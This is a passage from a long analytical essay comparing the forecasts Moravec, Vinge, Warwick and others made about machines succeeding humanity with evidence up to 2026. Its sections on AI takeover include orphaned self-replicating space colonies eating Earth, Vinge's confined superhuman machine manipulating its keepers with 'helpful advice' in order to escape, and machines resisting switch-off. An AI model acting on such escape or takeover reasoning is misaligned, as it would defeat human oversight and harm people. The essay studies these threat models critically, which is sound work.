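Searle's objection matters less to displacement than Penrose's. If Penrose is right, people can do something useful that computers cannot, and they would keep at least some of the work. Searle grants that the Chinese room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so a company that needed its Chinese letters answered could use the room and dismiss its translators. His argument is more relevant to whether succession would be good, because a world run by machines that understood nothing might contain nobody to enjoy it.

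### Firms that automate or fail

In Moravec's scenario, machines would displace people without having to seize anything, because companies would give them the work. Any company that refused would lose its customers to one that automated. *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*, a published talk evidently by Moravec, cites a slogan from the late 1980s, when American manufacturers were struggling against Japanese competitors, "automate, emigrate, or evaporate". A company that makes a small improvement to one process grows at the expense of its competitors, so full automation can arrive without anyone having planned it. Moravec told Platt that by around 2040 there would be no job that people could do better than robots.

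People who lost their jobs in factories and on farms could at first earn a living by serving one another. But Moravec argued that service workers depend on customers who earn their money in those industries, and robots do not spend wages. Money would collect in the automated companies, and in the extreme case robots would fill warehouses with goods that nobody could afford. The owners would still have money, and a small class of them could live like feudal lords while everyone else competed to serve them.

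Moravec did not believe that a majority with votes would tolerate this. He mentioned an early-1980s proposal by James Albus, head of the automation division of the US National Bureau of Standards, to give every citizen shares in trusts that owned the automated industries. Moravec himself proposed extending Social Security, the American state pension, to everyone by lowering the retirement age in stages to birth and taxing robot companies to fund it. In *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, Blair asked about labour-saving technology that never delivers the better life it promises. Moravec answered that redistribution was the only solution, "despite my free-market reflexes". He wanted international rules to make robot companies pay taxes to the local population wherever they settled.

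The companies would be intelligent machines, and people would control them by writing the law into their software. Powerful planning programs would work out what a company could do, while much simpler programs, containing all of corporate law, would determine which results it wanted. Moravec thought that such a company would have no desire to cheat. If one broke the law anyway, "police" clauses would make the lawful companies act against it together, and antitrust clauses would split up any company that grew too large. Platt objected that this was a second set of rules for dealing with breaches of the first, and that the arrangement seemed unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed, adding that everything would depend on how people set it up.

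The taxes are another weak point. Moravec expected poorer countries to attract robot companies with low rates. He expected communities that taxed too heavily to drive the companies away and learn to ask for less. But the revenue would be almost everyone's only income, and countries that undercut one another could push the tax far below what the companies could pay. His international rules would prevent that only if nearly every government followed them.

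### Income and votes without labour

Moravec's plan for humanity's retirement depends on the vote, which he called one of the very few advantages humans would retain. He saw no precedent or motive for extending it to robots. It is unclear whether the vote would still give people any power once nobody needed them.

Jan Kulveit and five co-authors developed this objection most fully in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests both because people control them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and because they cannot run without people. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it has reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content. If AI systems can do all this work more cheaply, that reason disappears. People could be displaced without any machine rebelling, because each company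 or ministry that replaces its staff may be making a sensible decision, and those that hold out fall behind their competitors.

Deliberate control would then weaken too, because companies that no longer depended on people would have the money to influence politics and culture, and the resulting laws and attitudes would favour further automation. Kulveit and his co-authors think people could permanently lose their influence this way without a sudden takeover, and they count that as an existential catastrophe. They expect competition between companies to weaken politics, whereas Moravec, whose scenario starts from the same competition, expected politics to correct the results.

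None of the countries that Moravec used as models for a retired humanity has an idle population with political control over the source of its income. He thought the best models were Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where oil revenue and foreign workers fill the role of the robots and most citizens live securely. These countries show that a government can share out wealth that its citizens did not work for. But their citizens cannot vote the ruling families out, and a government funded by oil has less need to bargain with its people than one funded by their taxes. Switzerland, his other model, is a democracy, but most Swiss citizens work.

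A defender of the plan can point out that pensioners keep their incomes and votes in most rich countries, although nobody needs their labour. People do not usually lose their rights when they stop being useful, and supporting everyone would cost a robot economy very little. These are good reasons to doubt that people would lose everything at once. However, today's pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and who can strike or, as soldiers, refuse to fire on a crowd. Nobody could do either in a fully automated country. *Gradual Disempowerment* is a theoretical argument about the direction of change and cannot establish how fast the change would happen, while labour statistics can show only whether it has begun.

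Moravec himself described another threat to the voters. Companies competing for customers would build increasingly accurate models of human psychology and "manipulate them with subtle cues and nudges, like adults redirecting toddlers". These customers are also the voters who are supposed to supervise the companies, and a company that can influence what they buy could probably influence how they vote on its taxes. Shareholders would be no safeguard either. According to The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), Moravec's book *Robot* describes automated corporations that people own only nominally, and in *Rise of the Robots* he imagined companies with no human investors.

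### Machines beyond human control

Moravec did not expect people to keep control permanently, even if the pension system worked on Earth. High taxes on large or dangerous plants would push companies to move their research into space, where sunlight and minerals were plentiful and there were no regulations. A small "seed colony" of robots on an asteroid could build whatever it needed, including copies of itself. People would control the colony through its parent company on Earth. But the company could go bankrupt, and then no one would supervise the colony. The result would be what Moravec described to Platt as "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife".

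Moravec predicted that the laws in the colony's software would matter less and less as it redesigned itself, since no voters would be there to correct the changes. He called such orphaned companies "Exes", as he did people who had left Earth to become machines. Exes would compete for matter and energy, and those that fell behind would be eaten. In time they would want the Earth as well. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," he said, though he believed the takeover would be "swift and painless".

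Voters could avoid some of this by banning self-copying factories in space or by requiring a way to shut them down if their owner failed. The lawful companies might also supply the planetary defence Moravec had in mind. However, he expected machines in space to develop faster than those in Earth's "tame economy", because they would face more competition and fewer restrictions. The rules that protected people from companies on Earth would therefore leave Earth weaker than the machines in space.

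Vinge expected people to lose control soon after the first superhuman machine appeared, perhaps within a month or two, or even a day or two. He reasoned that animals adapt mostly at the pace of natural selection, while people can try out possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that did the same much faster than people would outpace them in turn.

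A machine that thinks faster still has to wait for experiments to finish and factories to produce new parts. Minsky's essay suggests a way around this delay, though he was writing about copies of the brain. He supposed that nanotechnology, the construction of things atom by atom, would provide a million machines that each placed a thousand parts a second, enough to assemble a trillion parts in about 17 minutes. Nobody had such machines in 1994, so a runaway lasting only days required a revolution in manufacturing at about the same time as the one in machine intelligence.

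Eric Drexler, an engineer who had popularised nanotechnology, thought people could confine superhuman machines, physically or with built-in rules, and use their results safely. Vinge disagreed. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house with only limited data links to masters who thought a million times more slowly. One minute for the masters would last almost two years for the prisoner. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that also happened to set him free. He called this kind of mind, an ordinary human one that runs fast, "weak superhumanity". A strongly superhuman mind would differ from a human one as a human mind differs from a dog's, and he doubted that a dog thinking at very high speed for a thousand years would arrive at any human insight.

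Vinge's comparison assumes that the machine, like a human prisoner, wants to get out, but it might not. Even with plenty of time to think, a prisoner who knows nothing about the lock or the guards may never find a way past them. However, people would build the machine for its advice, and each useful answer would give it some influence on the outside world. A machine that could communicate nothing would be safe, but nobody would pay for it. Vinge's argument is a strong reason not to rely on confinement alone, though it does not prove that confinement must fail.

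Vinge and Moravec disagreed more sharply about built-in rules. Vinge believed that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the dangerous models. Moravec thought that people could "buy enormous safety" with such rules. Keeping people enslaved takes force and constant vigilance because they have inherited needs of their own, but engineers could build a robot that enjoyed the role. The two men differed over how much ability a machine must lose to be safe, and neither had measurements. If the loss is small, customers may well prefer a machine they can trust, and competition would then favour safety.

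Kevin Warwick rejected the idea that people could simply switch the machines off. In an article for a British newspaper for academics, he argued that an army that switched off its own machines in wartime would be very vulnerable, and that the internet was already too large, and people too dependent on it, for anyone to turn it off. Times Higher Education's *The latest in silicon implants* reports that he gave the computers that ran the stock market as another example. In his book, he also attributed automation to economic pressure and predicted that arms races would give military robots more and more autonomy. He thought that self-modifying machines might develop something like a will to survive, and that these would be the hardest to switch off.

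Warwick's example of the internet in the 1990s shows that people can become unable to switch off even an unintelligent system because they depend on it. But depending on a machine is different from being ruled by it. The internet had no purposes of its own, and engineers kept altering and replacing its parts while it ran. His military example is stronger, because an enemy would immediately exploit any pause.

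### Whether greater intelligence brings dominance

In *Kevin Warwick*, Christopher asked Warwick what evidence he offered to people who doubted that machines would take humanity's place. Warwick replied that the logic was fairly simple. He argued that humans are relatively dominant on Earth because of their intelligence, so more intelligent machines would dominate humans.

Warwick's argument generalises from a single species, humans, who are also set apart by their hands, language and ability to cooperate in millions. A lone, unarmed person would not dominate a group of chimpanzees. Within human societies, the most intelligent people seldom hold the most power. If intelligence meant whatever enables its owner to dominate, Warwick's conclusion would be true by definition, but nobody could tell from a machine's skill at chess or mathematics whether it was intelligent in that sense.

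One reply is that the differences in intelligence between people are small, so they may be a poor guide to what would happen with a machine as far above humans as humans are above chimpanzees. Machines could also gain advantages other than intelligence. Platt pointed out that a robot could pass on a skill it had mastered as easily as sending a program over the internet, so millions of robots could share the work of learning. Machines might also become numerous enough. Minsky calculated that a machine that copied itself once a week would have a billion copies in less than a year, which is correct because thirty weekly doublings are enough.

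The argument that machines would come to dominate people is far more convincing if the machines are also numerous, fast and in control of essential work than if they are only intelligent. In Moravec's scenario and in *Gradual Disempowerment*, though, people hand over that control, and they could in principle refuse to, at least at the start.

### What would become of people

Moravec described humanity's future in several ways besides "retirement". In *Mind Children* (1988), he wrote of a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny". In 1991 he pictured the Earth as a nature preserve, with machines in space paying for its upkeep, and the article in *The Futurist* adds that people might become pets. Anyone who wanted to grow beyond set biological limits would have to give up their pension, their vote, their legal status as a human being and the right to live on Earth, but would receive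 enough money to settle in space.

People could join the machines by uploading, which Moravec described in *The Universal Robot* as a surgical operation on a conscious patient:

1. A robot surgeon places a hand full of microscopic instruments on the surface of the brain and scans the top few millimetres.
2. It writes a program that models this layer and compares the program's signals with those of the living tissue.
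3. When the two match almost perfectly and the patient is satisfied, the program takes over the layer's work and the surgeon removes the tissue.
4. The surgeon repeats the process layer by layer until the skull is empty, then connects the simulation to a new body.

Because the operation is gradual and there is no obvious moment at which the patient dies, Moravec concluded that the patient survives. But an accurate simulation would report feeling no change whether or not the original person was still there, so its report is not evidence that the patient survived. Moravec also expected the patient to change greatly afterwards. The new mind could run 10,000 times faster and adjust its own boredom, and its friends would soon complain that it had become more like the machines than like the human it once was.

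Moravec saw uploading as an escape for individuals. Minsky expected humanity in general to take a similar route, so he did not foresee a separate race of successors. But when he tried out his ideas on several audiences, at least three quarters of the people seemed to feel that human lives were already too long. If many people refused to alter themselves, those who did would stand in much the same relation to the rest as Moravec's robots did to his human pensioners.

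Vinge thought physical extinction was possible but perhaps not the most frightening outcome. Larger machines might use minds of roughly human ability as components, some of them so devoted to a single task that a person like them today would be considered mentally ill. He cited a rule he attributed to Good: treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. Vinge admired the rule but admitted that it was hard to explain what a superior being would gain by following it.

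### Whether anyone could stop it

Vinge argued that development would continue even if every government understood the danger and was "in deadly fear" of it. He reasoned that each advance in automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a ban merely ensures that someone else gets it first. *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100* put the chance of stopping the new technologies at "essentially zero", partly because they needed no special materials and people could develop them on a small scale. Moravec compared himself and others like him to mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder. He also told Platt that people would have a choice, because they could decide whether to buy a cleaning robot, then one that learned, and so on. Both statements can be true, since people could choose each new robot without intending the eventual result that robots succeed them.

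In *March of the Machines*, Warwick considered a takeover all but inevitable, yet he called for an urgent treaty against the proliferation of superhuman machines, which suggests he thought it might still be prevented.

A game with invented numbers helps to show when Vinge's argument holds. It is only an illustration, and none of the forecasters proposed it. Two powers each decide whether to race towards superhuman machines or hold back. The table gives one power's payoffs, and the other faces the same choice.

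| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 2 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

A power that races receives 3 instead of 2 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other also races. Racing is better in both cases, so both powers race and receive 1 each, although each would have received 2 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it matches Vinge's claim that fear alone would not stop anyone.

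Now suppose that the two powers sign a treaty, that inspectors catch half of all breaches, and that a power caught racing loses 4. The average penalty for racing is then 2, which lowers its payoff from 3 to 1 if the other power holds back, and from 1 to minus 1 if the other races. Holding back still yields 2 or 0, so it is now better by 1 whatever the other does. Since the technology is the same in both versions, the claim that "it cannot be stopped" is about detection and punishment as well as technology, and anyone who makes it has to explain why no workable treaty could change the payoffs enough.

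The explanation might be that inspectors would catch very few breaches. If they caught only one in ten, the expected penalty would be 0.4 and racing would again be the better choice. Nuclear weapons inspectors can track uranium and large industrial plants, but a few programmers with ordinary computers would be much harder to find. The more specialised hardware a superhuman machine requires, the less this comparison favours Vinge. The prize might also be much bigger. If racing alone were worth 10 instead of 3, and inspectors caught half of all breaches, the penalty would have to exceed 16 to deter a power from racing.

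However, the numbers rest on the assumption that whoever wins the race controls the result. If Vinge is right that confinement fails, a power might do worse by racing alone than if both held back, even without a treaty. Each power would then want to hold back if it trusted the other to do the same, so the main problem would be trust. The numbers also cover only a single round, whereas powers that deal with each other for many years can reward restraint and retaliate for breaches.

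The game also assumes that someone can carry out inspections and impose the penalty on a powerful state. If dozens of companies and governments were involved instead of two, a single one that stayed outside the treaty could undo it. The table shows payoffs only for the two powers that make the choice, and leaves out the losses of everyone else who would have to live with the result.

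## The forecasts compared with events up to 2026

By December 2026 the forecasters' dates for hardware had passed or were close enough to check. Moravec's dates for humanlike robots and the end of human work were still more than a decade away, and Vinge's range for superhuman intelligence ran to 2030. Events up to then could show only whether the earlier steps toward these outcomes had arrived on time and in the expected order.

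### What $1,000 buys

Moravec expected a home computer costing about $1,000 to carry out 10^14 instructions per second before 2030. The closest thing on sale in 2026 is a graphics card, a circuit board designed for video games. Its chip applies the same arithmetic to thousands of numbers at once, which is mostly what AI programs do. In late November 2026 the RTX 5070, a mid-range card with an NVIDIA chip, cost at least $839.99, not including the rest of the computer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Get the cheapest RTX 5070 around this Black Friday* (2026).

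How close this card comes to 10^14 depends on what counts as an instruction. Moravec's example of an instruction was adding two ten-digit numbers. NVIDIA gives the card a peak rate of 3.1 × 10^13 operations per second on 32-bit numbers, and 32 bits can represent whole numbers up to about four billion. That rate is the product of 6,144 cores, 2.5 billion clock ticks per second and a factor of two, because a core can multiply two numbers and add a third in one step. Moravec would probably have called that step a single instruction, which would halve the figure. A graphics chip also sends each instruction to a whole group of cores at once, so counting only the instructions sent would give a far smaller number.

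The card has separate circuits, called tensor cores, for neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting the strength of connections between many simple units. Tensor cores gain speed by using shorter, less precise numbers.

| What is counted | Peak rate per second | Share of Moravec's 10^14 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps by the ordinary cores | 1.5 × 10^13 | 15% |
| 32-bit operations by the same cores | 3.1 × 10^13 | 31% |
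| 16-bit operations by the tensor cores | 1.2 × 10^14 | 120% |
| 8-bit operations by the tensor cores | 2.5 × 10^14 | 250% |
| 4-bit operations by the tensor cores | 4.9 × 10^14 | 490% |

Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit rates but notes that modern AI training typically relies on faster, less precise arithmetic. Moravec's own paper offers a precedent for counting the faster rates, since it credited Deep Blue with 3 million MIPS when it played chess and only about 1,000 MIPS for anything else. The tensor cores are specialised in the same way, so their rates are relevant if neural networks are enough for human-level intelligence; otherwise, the ordinary cores' rates are.

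The figure for chips in AI data centres is similar. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, multiplies each chip's operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits, to compare chips that use different number formats. At the end of 2025, an average dollar spent on AI chips bought 1.4 × 10^12 of these bit-operations per second. $1,000 therefore bought about 9 × 10^13 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 1.8 × 10^14 on 8-bit numbers. These are peak rates, and real programs may run much more slowly.

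A year earlier, the same money bought a faster gaming card, the RTX 5080, which performs 5.6 × 10^13 operations per second on 32-bit numbers. It cost $990 in November 2025, according to PC Gamer's *The latest graphics cards are all increasing in price* (2026). By October 2026 it cost $2,200 in the United States, mainly because of a shortage of memory chips, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 5080 Super rumor suggests it's now delayed* (2026). TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) put the rise for graphics cards in general at 35 per cent in three months.

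Over the longer period, the price of computing fell more slowly than Moravec had reported. The increase from his 500 MIPS in 1998 to the lowest figure in the table amounts to 14.9 doublings in almost 29 years, or one every 23 months. Counting 16-bit operations instead gives one every 19 months. If computing power had kept doubling every 12 months, as he believed it was doing in the late 1990s, $1,000 would now buy about 2.5 × 10^17 instructions per second, thousands of times the actual figure. His date has held up because he set it later than that rate implied. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar grew by 49 per cent a year between 2023 and 2025, almost exactly Nordhaus's average for 1940 to 2002. At that pace, a card at the RTX 5070's price would reach 10^14 operations per second on 32-bit numbers in late 2029, just within Moravec's limit.

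Kurzweil's forecast that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by about 2020 failed. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) lists a data-centre chip with about 10^14 FLOP/s at about $10,000 that year, so $1,000 bought roughly 1/2,000 of what Kurzweil had forecast. Bostrom's forecast, which did not specify a price, did better. He expected a supercomputer to reach 10^17 operations per second, his upper estimate for the brain, between 2015 and 2024. Carlsmith lists the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s in 2020, for about $1 billion.

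Memory has fallen much further behind. Moravec thought a brain's worth of memory was 100 million megabytes, about 8,000 times the RTX 5070's 12,000. He treated one megabyte per MIPS as a constant ratio, but such hardware now has less than a thousandth of that. The shortfall is serious because a processor is idle while it waits for data. Carlsmith mentions Eugene Izhikevich, who could not store the 10,000 terabytes of connection strengths in his brain simulation and had to regenerate its anatomy at every time step.

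### Later estimates of the brain

Moravec's 1998 target of 10^14 was ten times higher than the one in his 1994 talk. He gave the retina a billion computations per second both times, but in 1994 he multiplied that by 10,000 instead of 100,000 to estimate the whole brain, which gave 10^13. The RTX 5070 exceeds the 1994 figure on every count in the table.

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for his report for the foundation Open Philanthropy and considered four methods of estimating how much computing power it takes to match the human brain. Moravec's retina calculation is an example of his "functional method", which starts from a part of the brain whose work computers can already do and scales up. Carlsmith gave less weight to such estimates because the retina may differ from the rest of the brain, and because nobody knows how much computation the retina's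 full job takes. Some recent neural-network models of retinal cells imply higher figures than Moravec's.

Carlsmith relied more on estimates of the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance. He found values from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible. He also derived an upper limit from physics. Erasing one bit of information requires a minimum amount of energy, and at body temperature the brain's roughly 20 watts could power at most about 7 × 10^21 erasures per second. If each operation erases at least one bit, the brain cannot perform more operations per second than that. He only briefly discussed his remaining method, which infers computation from the amount of communication inside the brain.

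He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that there was less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s would be needed. The 10^15 figure is not a minimum, because it is easier to show that an amount is enough than to show that a smaller amount would not be.

Newer work has not narrowed the range. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, still used Carlsmith's 10^15 as the human benchmark. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) adopts 10^16 from a literature that runs from 10^15 to 10^17, and attributes the spread to differences in what researchers count. Including the processing in a neuron's branches, and then the slower chemical signals, raises the total by orders of magnitude. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.7 × 10^18. It counts 1,000 to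 10,000 operations for each pulse and assumes that every neuron fires 1,000 to 2,000 times a second, the most its recovery time permits. Bostrom had assumed 100 signals a second, and most of the gap between the two estimates comes from assumptions like these.

Simulating individual neurons takes more computation than Moravec's method of reproducing what groups of them do. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a fairly simple simulation of a mouse brain needs about 10^14 FLOP/s, as much as Moravec estimated for a human brain. A single modern data-centre chip can calculate that fast, but the simulation also needs one to two terabytes of memory, and no such chip has more than 288 gigabytes.

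At Epoch AI's growth rate, and counting 16-bit operations, $1,000 would buy Carlsmith's 10^15 operations per second in about 2032 and the 10^16 given in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* in about 2038. Carlsmith's plausible range, from 10^13 to 10^17, spans 13.3 doublings, or about 23 years at that rate. Moravec's estimate was reasonable by later standards, but estimates of this kind are too imprecise to support a forecast for a particular decade.

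### The flooded landscape

Moravec compared computers to a rising flood, with the height of the ground representing human competence. Arithmetic and rote memorisation lie in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks.

Moravec based the heights on his view of evolution. Human ancestors survived for hundreds of millions of years by seeing and moving better than their competitors, whereas abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and people do it badly. In his 1994 talk, he recalled that the reasoning programs of the 1960s did about as well as college freshmen, while the best robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks.

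In 1996, a computer took five weeks to prove the algebra conjecture that Moravec cited. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. It ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end.

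Theorem proving therefore covers a range of heights in Moravec's picture, from school exercises to the most famous problem in mathematics. Thirty years separate these two proofs, and chess programs took about forty years to go from hopeless to champion. So the picture shows the order in which machines enter fields better than it shows how long they take to master each one.

Games that people can play without instructions test something close to everyday competence, though his landscape does not include them. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) launched *ARC-AGI-3*, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments. People could solve all of them, while the leading AI models scored under 1 per cent. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with software adapted to the company's models and 70.3 per cent on the standard setup, according to results quoted by Mowshowitz in *Astra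 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The software around a model can therefore make a large difference to its score. Even the lower score was about 70 percentage points above the best results of eight months earlier, and a forecaster who had seen only those results would have had no reason to expect such a rise.

Machines have made less progress on physical tasks. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, Artificial Analysis (2026) tested general-purpose language models on ten tasks in which they controlled a simulated humanoid. The best model, again GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a real humanoid had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success.

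That is impressive for the kind of machine Moravec had expected by 2010, but it was a proof of concept on one type of job, and a 96 per cent success rate means one failure in every 25 attempts. In the 2008 revision of *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec wrote from experience that customers wanted six months without trouble and rejected robots that worked perfectly for a month and then fell down the stairs or wedged themselves in a corner.

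Machines reached expert level in conversation while they still had trouble handling objects, although Moravec had expected both social interaction and handling objects to be among the last abilities they would master. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. But persuasion is only part of social life, and nobody has shown a robot that can calm a frightened child or run a classroom.

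His evolutionary explanation cannot easily account for this, since getting on with other members of the group is also an ancient skill. The supply of examples may explain it better. People have written down a great deal of argument, advice and mathematics that neural networks can learn from, but no comparable record exists of how fingers move to tie a shoelace.

Moravec's predicted order of robot generations was less accurate than his landscape metaphor. He expected reasoning to come last, in the 2030s, but companies built the reasoning models used in the Artificial Analysis test before the testers gave them a body.

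Moravec had said he would be wrong if robots with as much computing power as the brain could not master some skill. Researchers have had single chips that match his estimate of the brain's power, 10^14 operations per second, since at least 2020, but robots still lag behind people in dexterity. That does not yet meet his condition, because the brain's power may be 10 or 100 times his estimate, and because robots are improving quickly and he gave them until 2040.

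Vinge's forecast requires machines to drive further progress, so high scores alone do not bear it out. Machines can now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for over a century, but their record in improving AI is mixed. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), a test by Epoch AI, asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Two newer models did better, though they already knew of the method. Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 has four years left.

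### Jobs and income

Moravec expected people to lose their economic role before they lost anything else, so succession by his route should first become visible in employment. Call centres are a good test because chatbots do much the same work. Revelio Labs (2026), in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, put call-centre employment 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries studied, half of the workers who moved on found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

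The fall is small for one of the most exposed occupations, and it has not happened everywhere. The Philippine industry association counted about 60,000 additional workers in its contact centres and business process firms in 2025, according to The Straits Times's *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026).

Figures for the whole American economy point the same way but are harder to interpret. In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that 2026 was on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The share would fall if machines were taking over work and their owners were keeping the proceeds, but it would also fall if profits rose for other reasons.

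Productivity figures give some evidence of whether machines are replacing workers on a large scale, because companies would then produce much more for each hour that people worked. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, found that output per hour had grown only 2.1 per cent in a year, a rate at the low end of its range over the previous two years. At that rate, output per hour would take 33 years to double.

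These changes fall far short of succession. Workers still receive about half of American income, and a decline in their share does not mean that machines have acquired purposes of their own or that people can no longer direct them. The figures fit the early part of Moravec's scenario and the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people lose influence as economies stop needing them, but they fit equally well with an ordinary wave of automation that stops well short of either outcome.

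Moravec expected robots to outdo people at every job in about 2040. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a panel's forecasts of when AI will outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that this happens within the century. The median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of predicting events, said 2047. These dates are later than Moravec's even though the panel's target is easier, since it excludes physical jobs such as plumbing and nursing. But the panel answered in April and May 2026, before the November results in mathematics and on ARC-AGI-3.

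Even AI that met the panel's standard might remain a tool. The institute's question is about what AI can do, and whether AI displaced humans would depend on what companies, governments and voters did with it.

### Whether the method worked

Moravec had applied the same method before. In *Mind Children* (1988) he estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations per second and expected a $10 million supercomputer to match it by 2010. The hardware came early, in 2003, when Virginia Tech built System X out of 1,100 Apple computers for about $5 million. It ran at about 10^13 FLOP/s, but nobody knew how to make such a machine think, and there was still no human-level AI by the end of 2010.

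Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, began with this forecast in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), which criticizes every attempt to use the size or computing power of the brain to predict when AI will arrive. He argued that brains and computer programs use resources so differently that you can infer very little about what one will need from what the other consumes. He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that thinking machines would arrive in the year engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts. He also held that researchers need less computing power as they learn better methods, and that with poor enough methods even a vast computer achieves nothing.

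Events since then support the second argument. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that, for frontier models, the price of reaching a given score on a test of AI fell each year to between a fifth and a tenth of what it had been. Chips improved by about 49 per cent a year, which explains only a small part of that fall. Prices include profit margins, so they don't measure computing alone, but such a steep fall is hard to explain unless the same ability needs less computing over time. So there is no fixed amount of computing at which a machine acquires the ability, and an estimate of the brain's computing power cannot provide one.

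Moravec's broader thesis, that AI improves as fast as researchers get access to faster hardware, seems to have held up better. The great advances of the past fifteen years came from neural networks, an old idea that needed far more computing than earlier researchers had. This supports the claim that more computing helps, but not the choice of 10^14 as the point at which it would be enough.

The method also leaves out most of the computing required, since a neural network takes much more to train than to run. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, a program that recognises images. It needs about 10^10 operations to classify a picture, but training it took about 10^19, a billion times as many. Moravec recognised the difference and suggested training robots on supercomputers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own computers. But his date was for the cheap machine that would run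 the program, and when someone could create the program depended on how much anyone was willing to spend.

Moravec expected nobody to spend a fortune on imitating a person, and he based his date on the $1,000 home computer. That computer had little to do with how advanced AI arrived. In the last quarter of 2025, buyers spent about $60 billion on AI chips, according to Epoch AI. Companies train a model once in a data centre and then let millions of customers use it over the internet, so the machine can be expensive as long as each answer is cheap.

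His hardware forecast therefore worked because the price of computing followed a long trend and he extended it cautiously. His date for the hardware was close to the years in which AI became highly capable, but this was due more to luck. His estimate of the brain's computing power may be ten times too low, the price he used turned out to be irrelevant, and he did not estimate the cost of training.

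### Which forecasts people remember

Even a forecast whose reasoning did not rely on luck may look good only because people have forgotten the others. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, gathered 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. If the dates were guesses spread evenly over a century, nine or ten would fall in each decade. Whenever in that century human-level AI arrived, several forecasters would seem to have known, and readers would return to their books and overlook the other 85 or so predictions.

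Armstrong and Sotala found that more than a third of the predictions they studied placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when the forecaster was writing. They also found that experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and like earlier predictions that had already failed. This makes it doubtful that expertise contributed much to the dates, though some individuals may still have reasoned well.

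Muehlhauser (2016), in *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?*, cautioned against treating such a collection as a fair sample. About 70 per cent of the forecasts he examined came from the first generation of AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and a series of interviews from 2011 and 2012. People who know one another and read the same books do not make independent guesses, so if the 1990s group proves right, its forecasts will count for much less than the same number made independently.

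One way round the selection is to take a single forecaster and include his failures. The table does this for Moravec's main dated forecasts.

| Forecast | Due | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A $10 million supercomputer matches the brain (1988) | 2010 | Hardware early by his figure, without human-level AI |
| General-purpose robots with the abilities of a reptile (1994) | 2000–2010 | Missed |
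| Robots that learn on the job, perhaps the world's largest industry (1994) | 2010–2020 | Missed |
| $1,000 buys 10^14 instructions per second (1998) | Before 2030 | Reached or still short, depending on what counts |
| Robots with human intellectual abilities (1999) | 2040 | Not yet due |
| Machines match people even at social interaction and hand-eye coordination (1998) | About 2048 | Not yet due; conversation well ahead of dexterity |

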